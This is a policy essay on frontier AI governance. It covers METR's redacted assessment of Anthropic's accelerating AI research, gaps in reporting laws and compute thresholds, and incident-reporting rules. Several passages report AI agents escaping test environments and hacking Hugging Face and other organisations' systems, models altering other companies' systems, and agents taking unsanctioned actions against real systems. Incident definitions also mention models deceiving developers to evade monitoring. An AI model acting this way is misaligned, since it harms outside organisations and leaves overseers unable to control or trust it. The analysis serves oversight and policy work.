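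Real incidents are a better guide to harm, but they still provide crude evidence. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This count depends on how investigators recognise the use of AI, and it does not measure the damage the attacks did. However, it makes it harder to argue that the progress exists only in benchmarks.

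The trends may also stop. The institute says its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says progress could plausibly slow or level off before 2030 because of shortages of data or energy. It says a dramatic acceleration is also plausible. So far the cyber estimates have all proved too slow, with each new result faster than the last, and METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Given this uncertainty, lawmakers have reason to plan for a range of speeds rather than assume that the fastest recent one will continue.

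In a letter that Burnham read from, the AI Security Institute said it believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but that it remained "highly uncertain". Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI at their summit in November 2027, but acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act. If the 4.7-month doubling continued, the time horizon would grow almost sixfold before the summit.

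### Rules that can keep up

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a well-designed legal system rarely has to respond to a new invention, because its strength is in general, stable principles. For example, fraud is illegal whether the fraudster or a model writes the emails. The article also warns that premature regulation can lock in early designs and stifle experiments.

This is a good argument against writing a new statute for every new model. It is weaker for harms that are very large or hard to trace, because general law mostly acts after the damage is done, against someone a court can identify. The stranger with the fine-tuned model may never be identified. The police also have to learn what fraudsters can now do, even though the law against fraud stays the same.

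Others would make the rules more flexible. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) argues that one-off legislation suits mature industries, and proposes rules with built-in feedback so that policymakers can correct loopholes and mistakes as they appear. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the goals and license competing private regulators to work out the technical methods. This might produce better tests sooner, but a private regulator that depends on AI companies for its income has a reason to be lenient with them.

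The simplest self-updating rule would put the erosion formula into the law, so that the threshold fell by a fixed factor every year. But the factor is hard to choose. If lawmakers chose 3 and the true value was 10, the threshold would be about 11 times too high after two years. If they chose 60 and the true value was 3, it would be 400 times too low and would burden many harmless projects. An agency with the power to revise the number could correct such errors, but this would make it harder for companies to know years ahead which rules will apply to them.

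A law could instead impose duties when tests show that a model has a particular ability, regardless of how much compute went into it. Algorithmic progress would not weaken such a rule, but the rule would work only as fast as someone could run convincing tests, and tests go out of date, as the institute's cyber suite nearly has. Flexible rules can shorten the wait between a measurement and a legal response, but they don't speed up the measurement, and they make the government more dependent on it.

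Barnett favours acting early because nobody can say in advance where the points of no return are. For example, nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do once it is trained. The warning about locking in early designs applies much more to some early measures than to others. A rule on how developers must build their models could be obsolete within a year and still hold back better designs. A duty to report what a company is training and what its tests have found does not favour any design, is fairly easy to repeal, and gives regulators earlier access to the information that every later rule depends on.

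## What companies know and outsiders do not

A duty to report is useful only if companies know important things that outsiders don't. Outsiders can easily find the largest AI companies, and they can use satellite images and electricity data to estimate how many chips one of their data centres holds. But such estimates reveal almost nothing about how a company trains its models, how the models perform in its own tests, which finished models it has not released, or what its staff already use those unreleased models for. When Scherer called AI development opaque, he was thinking mainly of products that outsiders could not reverse-engineer, but frontier companies may also have models that outsiders have never seen.

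### What companies publish

AI companies decide how much to disclose about their models, and recently they seem to have disclosed less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each covering something a company could disclose, such as where its training data came from, how much computing power it used or how many people use the model. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in the middle.

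Some of that fall may come from changes in the index. The 2025 edition added indicators on data acquisition, usage data and monitoring, and it covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the averages do not compare the same companies on the same questions. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and how people used the models after release. An overseer needs compute figures to apply a compute threshold, and usage data to find out whether a model is doing harm.

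The index also concerns each company's flagship model. A company could score well on it while keeping a much stronger model to itself.

### Internal deployment

A company can deploy a model internally before releasing it publicly, or without releasing it at all. Engineers may have the model write code, and researchers may let it design and run experiments, with many copies working at once. The company relies on the model for this work and may give it access to real code and computers, whereas in testing the company is trying to find out what the model does.

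Many product rules take effect at release because they exist to protect customers. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, gives it to its staff in February and starts selling it in June. If the law requires the company to publish its test results at release, the public will get them four months after staff began using the model, and the duty will never apply if the company doesn't sell it. Before release, someone could steal the weights, the model could damage other organisations' systems, or staff could use it to build a more capable successor. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment and that testing them just before release does not adequately manage the risk.

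### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unusually close look at its internal use of AI, inviting it to review internal data and interview staff (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI itself.

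METR's review of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

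METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and results that a person or a program can grade. The main public evidence is a composite score that combines the results of many benchmarks, based on an index designed by Epoch AI. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one. A year at the new rate therefore brought about as much progress as 23 months at the old one:

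12 months × 1.9 ≈ 23 months

The true figure could be quite different. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the benchmark estimate ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, making the later rise look larger, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish, and it said it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Not all of its staff agreed on the conclusion.

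METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI's contribution to the research explained most of it, perhaps 80 per cent, but considered this very uncertain.

METR found a lasting change in pace more plausible once it included data on newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. In May, the AI Security Institute had been unable to rule out an isolated jump in its hacking tests.

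METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Mowshowitz notes that the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

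Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot check whether a second team with the same evidence would have settled on a figure of 2, rather than 1.3 or 3. The redactions do not justify dismissing the finding, however, because METR was free to publish its main conclusions, including some that were awkward for Anthropic, and the company broadly agrees with them.

### Two versions of a risk report

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above 2 plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one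 of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

The public wording may have been accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Outsiders could not have known how close the estimate was to 2 without seeing the private version.

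The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

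METR had disagreed with one of these reports before. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk, partly because it used a staff survey whose sample size, framing and broad questions made it weak evidence. An outside reader could find fault with that argument, but in August the important information was in a version that the public could not read.

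### Agents that got out of test environments

Outsiders also learned from the companies themselves that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer of 2026. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Anthropic later said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked real systems before being released.

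OpenAI itself did not learn of the Hugging Face breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). So a company may not know what its own agents are doing, and it can't report incidents it hasn't detected, even if it has a duty to. Outside testers from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research have also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents.

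The same two organisations published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, the day OpenAI released its own technical report. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so readers depend largely on OpenAI's account of what happened before and after that week.

The victim of a break-in may notice it and complain. If an agent had instead deleted records or switched off a safeguard inside the company testing it, people outside the company might have had no reason to ask questions.

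In Britain, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the minister for AI on 4 September what requirements, if any, companies had to report such incidents and whether those requirements were adequate, in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Later that month, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions, including whether the companies would accept mandatory reporting of serious safety incidents, such as deceptive behaviour or signs that human control was failing.

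The European Commission could go further because its AI Office had gained powers on 2 August to enforce the AI Act. The office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By mid-October it had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. It did so after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which draws on a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

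Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies and could begin that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still gathering basic facts. It had wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

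### The exemption for research

The AI Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Because both incidents happened during tests, legal experts questioned in October whether the Act applied to them. Stanciuc reports these doubts, and Constantin (2026) noted them at the time in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

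The exemption has a good reason behind it, because a university or a small company might give up on useful work if every experiment, including the many that fail, brought regulatory duties. But it also means that the AI Office's authority may depend on when a model is released. If a model on sale broke into Hugging Face, the office could ask whether its developer had met its duties, but it might have no authority under the Act if the model did the same damage a month before release. Other laws, such as those on computer misuse, might still apply.

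People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act gives this argument some support, because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies could reply that this limit applies to planned trials, whereas they had meant to keep their tests isolated.

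The Commission seems to have the better argument when a company already sells models subject to these duties, because how the company tests its next model is part of how it manages risk. The argument is much weaker for a company that has never put a model on the market. If courts read the exemption broadly, a company could keep a model outside the Act as long as it used the model only for research.

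### The reasons for secrecy

Companies have legitimate reasons not to publish some of what they know, but those reasons may not justify withholding it from a public body that agrees to keep it confidential.

On 27 November the chair of the Commons business committee, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted text of the METR assessment. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that he recognised the case for not publishing the material, but that Anthropic could still give it to the committee in confidence. He asked for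 a copy by 11 December.

Companies' most familiar reason for withholding information is to protect trade secrets. A training method may have taken many expensive experiments to find, and a rival that read about it could skip them. However, governments already handle such information. Drug companies tell regulators how they make their medicines, and tax officials see companies' private accounts. IBM's score of 95 also suggests that an AI company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although IBM has less to lose because it isn't competing to build the most capable models.

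Confidentiality depends on who receives the information. A regulator with trained staff and penalties for leaks is a safer recipient than a committee of politicians, whose work is mostly public. People also move between government and industry. Onwurah wrote to ask how the government would protect commercially valuable information held by ARIA, a public research funder whose chair was taking up a senior role at Anthropic. A competitor of Anthropic might want an answer before sharing secrets with a British public body. Conflict-of-interest rules could reduce this problem, but a promise of confidentiality alone would not be enough.

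Security is another reason for companies to withhold information. Details of a company's safeguards could help people get around them, and everyone who holds a copy of sensitive information is a possible target for thieves. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for access to public models and had later probed its systems, although it believed that they had reached nothing sensitive. A government agency with secrets from every leading AI company would be a more attractive target. Officials could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive documents at the company's offices and taking no copies. An overseer could also learn that a model exists, and when most employees began to use it, without receiving anything that would help someone steal or copy it.

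The concern about speeding up rivals is harder to assess because keeping methods secret can serve both safety and profit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. If progress is already too fast, publishing the methods behind it could speed it up further. But a company that cared only about its lead would also want to keep those methods secret, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart. Byrne wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. This seems too harsh a judgement of redactions in a public document, though it would be harder to dismiss if Anthropic also refused to share the material in confidence.

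Confidential disclosure to a regulator mostly addresses the concern about helping competitors, because regulators do not build competing models. The main exception is a government that wants its own country's AI companies to win and might pass useful information to them. An American company therefore has some reason to be more cautious with foreign authorities, but this does not justify withholding the evidence from every public body.

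Anthropic can share the material with outsiders, since METR's staff have already seen it. But METR is a private organisation that the company invited, and it had no power to demand what Anthropic withheld. A legislature can have that power, and Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full assessment, though he would rather have the redacted version than none. White's letter also mentions Amodei's proposal for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones. A regulator could enforce such a limit only if it could measure the speed, which would probably require much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

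Confidential disclosure to an agency would not by itself inform the public. An agency that saw both versions of the August risk report could have noticed the difference, but readers of the public version would not have known about it unless the agency was free to tell them. METR's agreement with Anthropic shows one way to provide that freedom. Anthropic could redact METR's assessment, but METR could still say where important evidence was missing and report that the public version understated the acceleration.

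## Reporting duties for AI developers

METR got its information about Anthropic because the company invited it in, and Anthropic could still decline individual requests. A legal reporting duty removes that choice. Its drafters have to decide which companies or models it covers, what the report must contain, who receives it and when, how to verify it, and what the penalty is for a missing or false report.

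A weakness in one part of a reporting rule can undermine the rest. A heavy penalty does little if nobody can verify the reports, because a company can lie and avoid it. If the duty to report depends on a number that only the company knows, the company in effect decides whether the law applies to it. If a report is due only at release, the company can use the model internally before then without reporting it.

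### Four sets of rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first legal compute threshold. It required companies to tell the federal government about any model they were training, or planning to train, with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP. Companies also had to report who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to elicit dangerous behaviour.

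A separate duty covered anyone with a very large computing cluster, who had to report its location and total power. It began at 10²⁰ operations per second. At that theoretical peak, a cluster could reach the model threshold in under two weeks:

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 12 days

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model that crosses it is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and allows the developer to argue at the same time that its model is an exception. The developer must then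 assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents, according to the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Until there is a formal European standard, companies can show that they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025.

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It puts its heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage.

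New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and the final amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of the wording of California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines.

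| | Order 14110 (revoked) | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10²⁶ FLOP; 10²³ for biological data; clusters of 10²⁰ operations per second | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Same as California |
| Content | Training plans, security, ownership of weights, test results, clusters | Notice of the model, serious incidents | Safety framework, report on each model, incidents, risks of internal use | Same as California, plus owners and contacts |
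| Recipient | Federal government, through the Commerce Department | The Commission and its AI Office | The public; Office of Emergency Services | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Timing | Ongoing, including before training | Two weeks for notice; incidents "without undue delay" | By release for model reports; every three months for internal use; 15 days for incidents | Same as California, but 72 hours for incidents |
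| Verification | None in the reporting section | Commission can demand information and evaluate models | No compulsory audit; ban on misleading statements; whistleblower protection | No compulsory audit; ban on misleading statements |
| Penalty | None in the reporting section | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

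Both states also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The revoked order gave the government the earliest warning, because it covered training that had not begun. The EU's rule comes close, because its two-week notification period can start before the model crosses the threshold. Neither California nor New York requires a company to announce a training run. California might first learn of a new model from a summary of the risks of internal use, which a large developer must send every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company specifies. In New York, the regulator must agree to any other schedule.

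New York requires a large developer to file a statement naming its owners and several contacts before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. The regulator will publish a list of companies that have filed, and can fine a company $1,000 for each day its statement is missing, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The statement does not cover what the company is building.

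In both states, every frontier developer must report critical incidents, but the fines apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and miss the reporting deadline without risking a fine under either act.

California's maximum fine is small for a large company, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The EU's maximum, set out in the European Commission's *Article 101*, grows with the company. At 3 per cent of annual turnover, it would be about $2 billion for a developer that had four quarters like that one. The EU can also impose this fine on a company that fails to supply information the Commission has requested.

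### The American position in 2026

Since January 2025, frontier developers in the United States have had no general federal duty to report what they are building. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, offers a voluntary arrangement instead. It requires the government to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

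The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several ways this could leave gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money, and a government system holding many sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

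Outsiders have trouble judging whether any of this has happened, because the government has not published the framework. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish it. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported in November that officials were still refusing to release details.

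Hess also reported that the review exempts open-weight models made by American companies. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thought that the exemption seemed to cover Chinese open models too, and used Meta as an example to argue against it. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, which could therefore escape review under the reported exemption. The exemption is odd because a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights.

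MacCarthy called the framework "voluntary in name only", because a company that refused would have to worry about export controls, which the government had already used in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Lawfare's analysis also described the framework as a licensing system in practice. If they are right, companies face real pressure but have no published rules setting out what they must do, and Congress and the public cannot check whether officials treat rival companies alike.

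Congress could replace the arrangement with a law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, as revised, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Their presence would reveal more about how the companies use models internally than any filing would.

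The three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. In contrast, a bipartisan congressional draft from June would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The draft would override SB 53, which does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments have to manage models that companies build in other countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reviews laws, guidance, strategies and proposals in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses or capabilities, and incident reporting. These jurisdictions have no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers.

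Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, the researchers found no binding duty on a model's developer to evaluate it. Existing duties mostly fall on companies that deploy or buy AI, supervised by agencies set up for other purposes. Agencies that evaluate models almost never have the power to act on the results.

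Schwab and colleagues' working paper uses data up to 30 July 2026, and the situation in some countries may soon change. Kenya and Nigeria, for example, are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers in the sample. For now, most of these governments depend on what companies publish or what another government passes on. California's law lets officials share incident reports with state and federal bodies but does not mention foreign ones.

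### The argument for compute thresholds

All four sets of rules in the table use training compute as a trigger. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, explain why this appeals to lawmakers. Their argument has three main premises:

1. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.
2. More capable models tend to pose greater risks.
3. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and others can check it afterwards.

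If these assumptions are true, a government can use compute to identify early on which models deserve attention. Reporting duties based on compute also spare small companies, universities and hobbyists, who cannot afford to spend millions of dollars on computing for one model.

Compute and capability were closely linked when the EU drafted its AI Act. Pre-training then accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to a 2025 post by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. (Google DeepMind has an interest in the question because rules like the Act's apply to it.) Reasoning training, the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, has since weakened the link between compute and capability.

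Epoch AI believes that OpenAI built its o1 model from GPT-4o with additional reasoning training. GPT-4o answered 48 per cent of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, and o1 on its high setting answered 77 per cent. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the score rose from 50 to 95 per cent. Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training took less than a tenth of the compute used for pre-training. A law that only counts total FLOP would therefore treat the two models as nearly the same size, despite the gap in their scores.

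Epoch AI also reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing four- or fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that started at a tenth of pre-training would catch up with it in roughly four to seven months. Such growth can't last long, because the total training budget soon limits it. However, it partly restores the usefulness of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, because California and New York count reinforcement learning, so a company that uses a lot of compute for it moves closer to the threshold.

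Distillation is harder to deal with. In an early example, researchers trained a small language model called DistilBERT to imitate a larger one, and it kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. Inference causes another problem, because giving a model more processing time, a web browser or coding tools can make it more capable without changing its training compute. In the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, models did much better without a token limit.

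These objections do not show that small projects can lead the field on their own. Reasoning training works well only on a strong base model, and distillation needs a teacher model, so a very large training run usually comes first. A compute threshold is a good way to identify the model from that run, but it works much less well for models later derived from it with less compute.

Pistillo and colleagues concede that compute does not track every risk. Biden's order reflected this by setting a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, since a specialised model could be dangerous in biology and useless for everything else. Harm also depends on safeguards and on how many people use a model, so a mediocre image generator with millions of users might produce more abusive pictures than any frontier model.

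The premise holds better for the harms that SB 53 covers, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack without human supervision, because a model has to be quite capable to do either. Even for these harms, the premise is a reason to suspect that a model is dangerous but doesn't establish that it is, which is why the EU lets developers argue that theirs is an exception.

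**Measuring and checking.** For pre-training, the premise holds fairly well. The trouble begins with decisions about what else to include. Take a company that trains a student model on text written by a larger teacher model:

| Use of compute | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the student | 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating the synthetic text | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
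| Training the teacher | 2 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

According to Epoch AI, Biden's order did not count synthetic data, so the total would have been 8 × 10²⁵ and the company would not have had to report the student. SB 53 counts the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" but does not mention synthetic data, so the company could argue that the total under SB 53 is also 8 × 10²⁵. The European Commission's guidelines do count synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, but the student would be far above the EU's threshold even without it.

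If the company that trained the student model also trained the teacher, California would already treat the company as a frontier developer, and it would have to report critical incidents involving the teacher. It might still not have to publish a report on the student. If the teacher belonged to a competitor, the student's developer might have no duties under SB 53.

More detailed accounting could close some of these gaps, but Epoch AI doubts that it could close them all. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 partly on tasks, tools and grading rubrics generated by other models, and companies also train reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Researchers do not know how much each of these contributes to the finished model, so even a complete count of FLOP would add together computation that differs greatly in value.

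### Filters and other triggers

Pistillo and colleagues would use a threshold as a first filter to select models for closer scrutiny, not to decide whether they are dangerous. This answers much of the criticism. A crude filter is acceptable if crossing the threshold triggers only light duties, such as sending a notification or test results. The case is much weaker if crossing it triggers expensive duties or a ban, because misjudging a single model then has serious consequences. The filter also misses dangerous models that fall below the threshold, unless the law provides another way to scrutinize them.

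The EU can update its threshold more easily than California can update its definitions. The European Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Among other things, it must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered.

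A trigger based on the company would avoid many disputes about counting. Regulators could cover all the significant models of any business that spent more than a set amount on AI development, including its distilled and internally used models. Epoch AI suggests regulating at the level of the organisation partly for this reason. SB 53 instead applies its heavier duties only when a company meets both a revenue test and a compute threshold. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, because investors may give an AI company billions of dollars before it sells much. Spending on research or computing would be a better measure, though it would raise its own accounting disputes about what to include.

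A reporting trigger based on capability is closer to what lawmakers care about. The EU's power to designate smaller models and the June order's cyber test both rely on capability. But such a trigger depends on testing, and a company that suspects its model is dangerous has a reason to test it lightly. A classified threshold makes this worse, because a developer cannot tell whether its model is covered without asking the government.

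Regulators could sensibly use compute or company spending to decide which developers must report, and test results to decide which must do more. Using test results still depends on the testing being done honestly, and incident reports can show where the tests failed.

### Incident reports

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights, and the second is loss of control of a model, but both count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

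The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have met this definition. Nobody reported deaths or injuries, and damage of more than $1 billion seems very unlikely. The break-in might have qualified if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to escape its monitoring. The theft of a model's weights would not count if nobody was hurt, even though the thief could keep and use the model for years.

Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53 with the EU's rules and found more gaps. Neither regime requires companies to report near misses or has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to count. Near misses are among the best evidence available before a disaster. The AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. An agency that received similar records from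 every company could start looking for patterns without waiting for injuries. The drawback is that it would receive more reports, many of them trivial, so a short standard form would probably work better than a full investigation of each near miss.

How soon a regulator learns of an incident depends on the reporting deadline and on when the clock starts. OpenAI learned of its agents' break-in a week after it happened. If the incident had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have allowed a report 22 days after the event, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have allowed one ten days after. New York's clock also starts once the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the company can't delay by putting off a formal conclusion. A faster first report is less complete, but both states let companies amend it.

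Companies may hesitate to report because they fear blame. The European Commission's template for serious incidents therefore makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. To encourage candour, California exempts incident reports from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions shared with state legislators may be redacted to protect trade secrets. Secrecy makes sense for the details of a security flaw but is harder to justify for the number of incidents at each company, which would help customers and investors and reveal little to competitors.

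### Employees as a check

An employee may know that a report is misleading when no outsider could know it. For example, someone at Anthropic could have compared the public and private versions of the August risk report without waiting for METR.

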